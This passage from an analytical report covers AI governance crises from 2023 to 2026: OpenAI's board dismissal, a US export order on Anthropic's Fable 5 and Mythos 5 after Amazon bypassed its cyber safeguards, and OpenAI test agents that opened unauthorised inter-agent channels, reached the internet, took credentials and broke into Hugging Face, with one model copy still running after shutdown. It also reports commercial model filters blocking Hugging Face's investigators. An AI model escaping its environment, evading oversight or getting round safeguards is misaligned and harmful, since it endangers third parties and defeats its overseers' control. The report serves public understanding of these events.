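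But the count is weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the deal. Once nine in ten had signed, anyone who hadn't was easy to notice. Toner said employees had been led to believe that the only possibilities were Altman's return or the company's destruction. Signing was also much easier than resigning, and nobody found out how many would actually have left.

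Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

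WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a failed safety test might keep more of its staff. But it would still depend on them, because the engineers it needed to shut down a dangerous model could walk out.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic's employees could not reverse a government order by threatening to leave. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their software.

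Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier developer's models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

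Other accounts suggest the route was less accidental. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. These accounts could all be true, since officials may have asked several companies for their views and still heard about this flaw by chance.

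The warning reached people who already distrusted Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks before the order, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not needed a threat to cut off that access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

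On Friday morning Bessent met with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei. Officials said they were told that he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called absolutely false. What happened during the rest of the day depends on who describes it:

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
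|---|---|---|
| Was the release acceptable? | Anthropic knew someone could get around the safeguards and released the model anyway | The government helped test the safeguards and approved the release |
| How did the talks go? | Officials begged the company for hours to cooperate | Officials announced a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation |
| How serious was the flaw? | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof of a risk | The bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find |
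| How did Anthropic respond? | It dismissed the problem and would not withdraw the model | It asked for time and information and did not refuse to resolve the issue |

The accounts of the timing are mostly compatible. Anthropic's sources say that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon and announced the deadline in a call at 1 p.m. A 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30, but the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That left time for both an ultimatum and hours of persuasion. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen officials. One official told Axios that the talks had lasted for hours early on Friday, which fits the other accounts only if officials were talking to other Anthropic staff before they reached Amodei.

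The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Lutnick's letter gave no details about the flaw. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that it cited a different danger, that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries could use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. If foreign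 access was a large part of the worry, Amodei spent much of the afternoon addressing the wrong concern. Anthropic could hardly have known this, because it says the only evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a bypass.

### Was there a proper review?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that the letter did not go through a formal review by several agencies, and said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. But the bureau can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, and Kessler said those departments don't have to approve such letters.

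His answer may cover only half of the legal basis. Lutnick's letter also relied on a law about emerging technologies that lets the department set interim controls. A congressional letter of 18 June from the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in that law. The authority itself is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling such access an export is a considerable stretch, because someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives the model.

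Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and pointed to the federal testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not tell the committee what the centre had found before 12 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre later tested both the original safeguards and a strengthened version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

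Lutnick acted without a formal review, but the Treasury, the White House and the NSA all took part in some way on Friday. Wider technical scrutiny came mostly after the models were offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office then joined the technical discussions, and quotes a source who was surprised by how many agencies took part. A few hours of such discussion beforehand might have settled whether the flaw gave attackers anything new.

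The evidence on that question favours Anthropic. The company later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

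The officials' alarm was still understandable. Anthropic had told the world that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and now someone had got past them. Officials could not easily tell in an afternoon whether a narrow bypass was harmless or the first of many. One senior White House official said that colleagues who had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb were baffled that he would not take it offline to fix a known flaw. A voluntary weekend suspension would have harmed Anthropic far less than the suspension imposed on it.

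Officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how severe a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. On 12 June, officials and Anthropic were in effect arguing about whether that criterion should count.

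### How the government lifted the controls

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first round of talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick, citing significant progress, allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls, and Fable returned the next day.

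By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government therefore got much of what it wanted. In the process, defenders went 18 days without a tool they were using to find flaws in their own systems, and allied governments were confused because they had no warning.

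The order also influenced companies that never received one. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing system and that companies would not defy the White House now. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as mandatory. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau can limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process the president set out on 2 June.

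The order showed rivals that the government was willing to act, but did not make clear what would provoke it. An official told Axios that the government would want to check anything at the level of Mythos or above, though no published test defines that level. Companies could reasonably conclude that they should keep officials informed and answer their calls quickly, but they learned little about which test result should make them stop.

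### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a channel for unauthorised messages between agents, and saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June another alert led on-call staff to a cybersecurity test, where they found agents communicating too but advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

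On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders opened a security incident. They closed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the response leaders did not know about the unauthorised message channel or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a software security flaw and fixed it competently. Someone who had also known about the late-May observations might have asked why the agents kept looking for ways out.

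This failure was one of communication within a single company. A few people needed to tell a few colleagues, and they needed a rule that gave them a reason to do so. Competition played no part, since the information didn't have to leave the company and nobody had to worry that a rival would gain from a pause.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and made it public on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

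Safeguards on other companies' models hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face said this would usually take days. OpenAI has a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the two companies had connected the incident to OpenAI.

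On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's models had caused the breach. Two days later a monitoring alert pointed OpenAI's responders to unusual activity in their research systems. They traced it to the same cybersecurity test and began stopping it, but saw no connection to Hugging Face.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach and recognised other details. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, the companies had been investigating the same event separately, OpenAI with evidence of where the agents had come from and Hugging Face with evidence of where they had gone.

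OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had learned the source of the intrusion only that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement (2026) that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion by the time the two teams connected. The warning therefore came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it helped other companies understand what agents could now do.

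Stopping the model took longer than explaining it. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported having shut down all work involving the model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. These steps did not stop OpenAI's other training, and its August pause was separate. The later system that halts a job within 35 seconds is useful only if responders know about every copy.

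### Conflicting accounts of the discovery

Sources disagree about how OpenAI found out. Four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the companies first communicated around 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI says its first contact was on 17 July. Both may be right if the first message was a routine customer enquiry that never reached the people handling the breach.

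The disagreement about how OpenAI discovered that its agent was responsible is more important. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's public post. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relays from the same report that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI mostly credits its monitoring alert on the 19th. It said that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. If Reuters' sources are right, Hugging Face's post did more than OpenAI's monitoring to uncover the problem.

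The FBI's part is even less clear. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the breach to law enforcement agencies, without naming them. Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had alerted the FBI before OpenAI contacted the company about the attack. Paganini writes that OpenAI discovered the breach only after the FBI became involved, which could suggest that agents traced the attack and told OpenAI. The quoted passages from Reuters support only the order of events, and OpenAI's own account describes no FBI role in the discovery. The FBI declined to comment. The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had itself told federal authorities, but neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had answered by publication.

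OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the intrusion but leaves out the missed observations in May and June, the 5 July response and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes in those periods. The account is fairly candid, and in it OpenAI admits that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules on when to pass on concerns and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

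### Delays, reversals and missing channels

| Case | From first warning to main action | From action to reversal | Who lacked important information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Weeks | Less than 5 days | Employees and Microsoft |
| Order on Anthropic | About 1 day | 18 days | Anthropic, about the government's reasons |
| Hugging Face | About 8 weeks, from late May to 19 July | No reversal | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face |

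Once someone with authority had decided to act, the first step usually came within hours. Anthropic took its models offline the same evening, and OpenAI began stopping its test on the day of the alert. In the Hugging Face case, most of the eight weeks passed before anyone with the power to stop the tests understood why they should, so a faster way to shut them down would not have helped much.

The two reversals differ more than they appear to in the table. OpenAI's directors lost because the people they needed could leave together. The government lifted its controls after winning concessions, and a temporary stop is supposed to end once someone has dealt with the danger. In both cases, though, those who acted gave little evidence to the people affected, then spent days arguing about whether the decision was justified. Toner's defence of the secrecy is serious, since a chief executive who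 hears about a dismissal in advance can organise against it. It applies much less to the government, which risked nothing by showing Anthropic its evidence on a Friday afternoon unless the evidence came from secret sources.

Important warnings also reached people by luck. Amazon's finding reached the Treasury because Jassy happened to be on a call about something else. Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer but learned which one only when OpenAI's staff came across its credentials. Formal incident-reporting duties might fix part of this, though a report days later would not have helped Hugging Face on 11 July.

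None of these cases tested a joint pause. In June, Anthropic's rivals kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could do what had alarmed the government, so withdrawing Fable alone may have done little to reduce that danger. In July, every frontier developer could read Hugging Face's announcement, and any of them might have been responsible. If they had agreed beforehand to search their records after such an announcement and report what they found, OpenAI would have had a reason to start looking on 16 July, three days before its alarm went off.

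## Do public promises and appeals change what companies do?

An agreement to search company records after a public incident would still be only a promise, and AI companies have already made many promises. In May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies went further and publicly called for slower development. How much a rival should rely on such statements depends on what the speaker would lose by ignoring them.

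### What makes a promise credible?

A promise is credible if the company will still want to keep it when doing so means giving something up. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company whose rival pauses gets 4 by pausing and 5 by racing, so it gains 1 by secretly breaking a promise to pause. Suppose others discover the breach with probability d, and the company then loses L in fines, customers or staff. It keeps the promise only if d × L is more than 1. A loss of 2 is enough if discovery is more likely than not, but the loss has to be more than 10 if the chance of discovery is only 10%.

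A public promise can raise L, because employees and customers may punish a company that breaks a promise more than one that never made it. A specific promise raises d, because outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date more easily than they can settle whether it was careful.

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it. In September 2023, Anthropic sorted its protections into numbered levels and promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. It released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and it had changed the system in October 2024. It later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4, though without the detailed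 warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, where few people would look.

"I will pause if you do" is a much safer promise to make than "I will pause", but two such conditional promises don't start a pause. If Ana promises to leave work whenever Ben does, and Ben promises the same about Ana, both can stay all night without breaking their word. One of them has to go first, or a third person has to confirm that both are ready and set a time.

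### How pledges work in experiments

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues added pledges to the six-person disaster game described earlier. Groups that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. In half of the 40 groups, the researchers made three players pay €12 each in the opening rounds while the other three paid nothing, so some players were richer than others when they began choosing how much to give. Players in some groups could also announce, at two points in the game, how much they intended to give, but they didn't have to keep these pledges.

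Among groups whose members were equally rich, five out of ten reached the target without pledges and seven out of ten did with them. Among unequal groups, the number rose from two to six. With only ten groups per version, the difference among equal groups could easily be chance. The unequal groups that succeeded were mostly those whose richer members gave more, making up for what the poorer members had paid earlier. If that carries over to AI, pledges from the companies with the largest leads matter most.

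Pledges helped in that game because everyone knew the target. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, some groups didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent the disaster, and people in those groups pledged more than they gave. *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016), by the same researchers, tested whether having group members review one another would close such a gap. With the review, groups set higher targets and pledged more, but it had little effect on how much people gave.

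AI developers resemble the uncertain groups more closely, so the experiments suggest that public scrutiny alone will improve what companies say more than what they do. But the players were strangers who went home afterwards, whereas companies have employees and regulators who remember what they promised.

### When do safety policies require a stop?

The most detailed promises are in the companies' safety policies. The three leading developers each have rules for holding back a dangerous model, and those rules include provisions about competitors.

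| Developer and policy | When it must hold back | How a rival's behaviour changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has or will soon have a model that could automate its research, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar ones |
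| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It releases a model at a critical level only after an internal body accepts the case that the risks are acceptable | Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admits that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows a large drop, because the least careful company sets the limit for everyone. Suppose five companies all have this clause and safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a sixth releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. If the other conditions are met, each of the five may drop to just above 3.

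Anthropic's rule has a different gap. It applies when the company is far ahead, which is when a pause would set it back least, but not in a close race, when a joint pause would matter most. Google DeepMind justifies its clause by saying that one company's precautions do little for society if others don't take them. That is often true, but if every company waits for the others to adopt a safeguard, the result is the same as with Ana and Ben.

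OpenAI's rule has been tested in practice. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face intrusion might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time. In August it announced the two-week training pause already described. It cited both the intrusion and early signs that Astra might be Critical, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. By 11 September Astra was on sale. This is consistent with the rule, since OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its safeguards before the release, but OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were adequate.

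### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pause commitment that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Its main argument was that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, so the thresholds had not produced the clear public warnings it had hoped for. It added that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that the security the policy required at the highest levels seemed out of reach for one company acting alone. Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports instead.

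A reasonable argument for the change is that rivals could not have relied on the old rule if Anthropic would have rewritten it as soon as it became hard to keep, and a weaker promise that the company keeps may be worth more. But the old rule was valuable because it did not depend on what other developers did. It meant that Anthropic might act first, which some developer has to do when all of them are waiting for one another.

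The criticism peaked nine months later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it, and the organisers cited the February change. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and people who want AI to advance faster. With such different views, the signatories are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

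The statement shows that companies face some criticism for breaking or withdrawing a promise, even if it comes late. It may also discourage other companies from making promises, because a developer that never promised to pause is less likely to face such criticism and may best protect its reputation by promising nothing.

### From the June appeal to the nine hours of 12 September

In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that the world had no way to slow AI deliberately if AI systems began to speed up their own development. According to Nolan, its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase. Anthropic called for a verifiable option to pause and said it would slow down if its rivals did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always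 refuse. That is fair to the promise alone, but Anthropic also asked for a way to check on rivals, which would make refusals easier to see.

The employees' statement of 28 July made the same request. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including its DeepMind subsidiary. Staff of xAI were conspicuously missing.

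The statement asked the US government only to support work on the tools for a slowdown, so people could sign it without wanting one. That probably explains much of its support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories who had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger.

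*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 11 September that Altman had talked to OpenAI staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a dire public warning. The next morning Amodei published an essay, and by evening the heads of the four leading developers had all spoken. The times below come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

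| Time on 12 September (US Eastern) | Who spoke | Public message | Concrete commitment that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The industry must slow the growth of capabilities | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators at OpenAI |
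| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right but the details needed work | None |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He had considered earlier calls for a pause pointless, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because he thought a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

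The four leaders endorsed different things. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If every company did what Musk described, the most capable systems would keep improving inside the companies, where rivals and governments can't see them.

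### Why four companies can agree and none stop

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In its model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join an action before that person will. Suppose four companies with thresholds of zero, one, two and three are deciding whether to call for a slowdown. The first speaks regardless of what the others do, which is enough for the second, and their two statements are enough for the third. The fourth then joins as well.

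If only the second company's threshold changes, from one to two, the first company still speaks but no others do. The second and third are each waiting for two companies to speak, and the fourth is waiting for three. An observer would see unanimity in the first case and one outlier in the second, although only one company's threshold differs. The number of companies that speak is therefore poor evidence of how strongly each one feels.

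A simple chain reaction doesn't explain the events of 12 September well, although their order looks like the first case. Altman had raised a joint pause with his staff before Amodei's essay appeared. Musk joined after one other leader had spoken, but his company had stayed out in July when two rivals endorsed the employees' statement, so he cannot have been waiting for a fixed number of others to act first. All four had also seen the same hacks and resignations, and midterm elections were less than two months away. They might have spoken within days of each other even if none had been watching the others.

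A company also has different thresholds for speaking and pausing, because stopping a training run is far more expensive than posting on social media. Suppose the same four companies would pause only after 1, 1, 2 and 3 others had paused. All four call for a slowdown, but none slows down because each is waiting for another to start. If a law or an accident forced the first company to stop, the second would follow, then the third and the fourth. This requires each company to know that the others have paused, but unlike the four public statements, a training run can start or stop without rivals knowing.

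The same process can weaken safeguards. If four companies would relax their rules after 0, 1, 2 and 3 others, respectively, have done so, one careless developer is enough to lead all four to relax them. The clauses about competitors make such thresholds more likely.

David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposed the slowdown, made a similar point that night. According to Berkowitz, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the companies had only wanted regulation that favoured them. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. By his own account, then, OpenAI could meet at least part of the challenge alone.

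### The White House accord and competing limits

Neither the Chinese nor the US government, the two that matter most, supported a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On the morning of 29 September, President Trump promised that the US government would not limit AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He then signed the White House accord with leaders of the six companies.

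Under the accord's four layers of oversight, each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the document morally binding. It has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was still better than companies grading only their own.

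On 3 December, companies and officials set deadlines for the companies' promises. Each company is to hire an auditor by the end of the month, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, these promises are now some of the easiest in the industry to check, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. Unfortunately, they concern procedures, so a company could meet every deadline while training as fast as it can.

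Talks about how fast to develop AI have made slower progress. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. On 30 November the two leading companies published plans within hours of each other. Amodei wanted Congress to require a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve future ones.

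OpenAI instead proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards at each step. It prefers to measure intelligence by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A waiting period and an intelligence threshold could work together, but when two leaders propose different limits on the same day, the others have no obvious one to settle on.

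### What changed after the appeals?

The September appeals could not have caused OpenAI's first pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's essay. The July statement could have contributed, but OpenAI attributed the decision to the intrusion and to Astra's abilities. The company also had specific problems of its own to fix when it acted in September. It paused again for 11 days because a model had escaped, and on 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet its standards in testing.

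Anthropic's delay is better evidence that an appeal can influence the company that makes it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety work. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues in the meantime. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time.

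Tech Trenches argues, sceptically, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the company did postpone something, because the prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Investors can therefore punish a false claim about the past delay, but they have much less power over the decision to resume, since Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is good enough.

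Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before it uses new frontier models to build better ones, but it chose 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. A 14-day wait would take up less than a third of that interval, while a 60-day wait would exceed it. Anthropic presumably chose the shorter period because its rivals have none, although Amodei has said that the company may lengthen it.

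Those two releases, which people often cite to argue that the appeals were insincere, are weaker evidence than they seem. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the stock market listing. But Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, and Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

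Measures of capability show no slowdown in 2026, but they are weak evidence of whether the leaders' appeals worked, because most of the year's progress came from decisions that companies made before September. A training run that starts in January instead of November cannot affect the capabilities of models on sale in 2026. The measures do show why the leaders were worried. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) cites OpenAI's own perplexity chart, on which lower scores are better. The score was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and had fallen by less than 0.10 by the end of 2025. It then fell by more than 0.16 in less than a year, reaching 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and then 0.73 for an unreleased model. METR also found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

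The clearest change is that outsiders are allowed to see more. A month after Amodei's promise, six METR employees had office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was redacted.

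Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Press attention may have helped, though nobody outside the talks can tell how much. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

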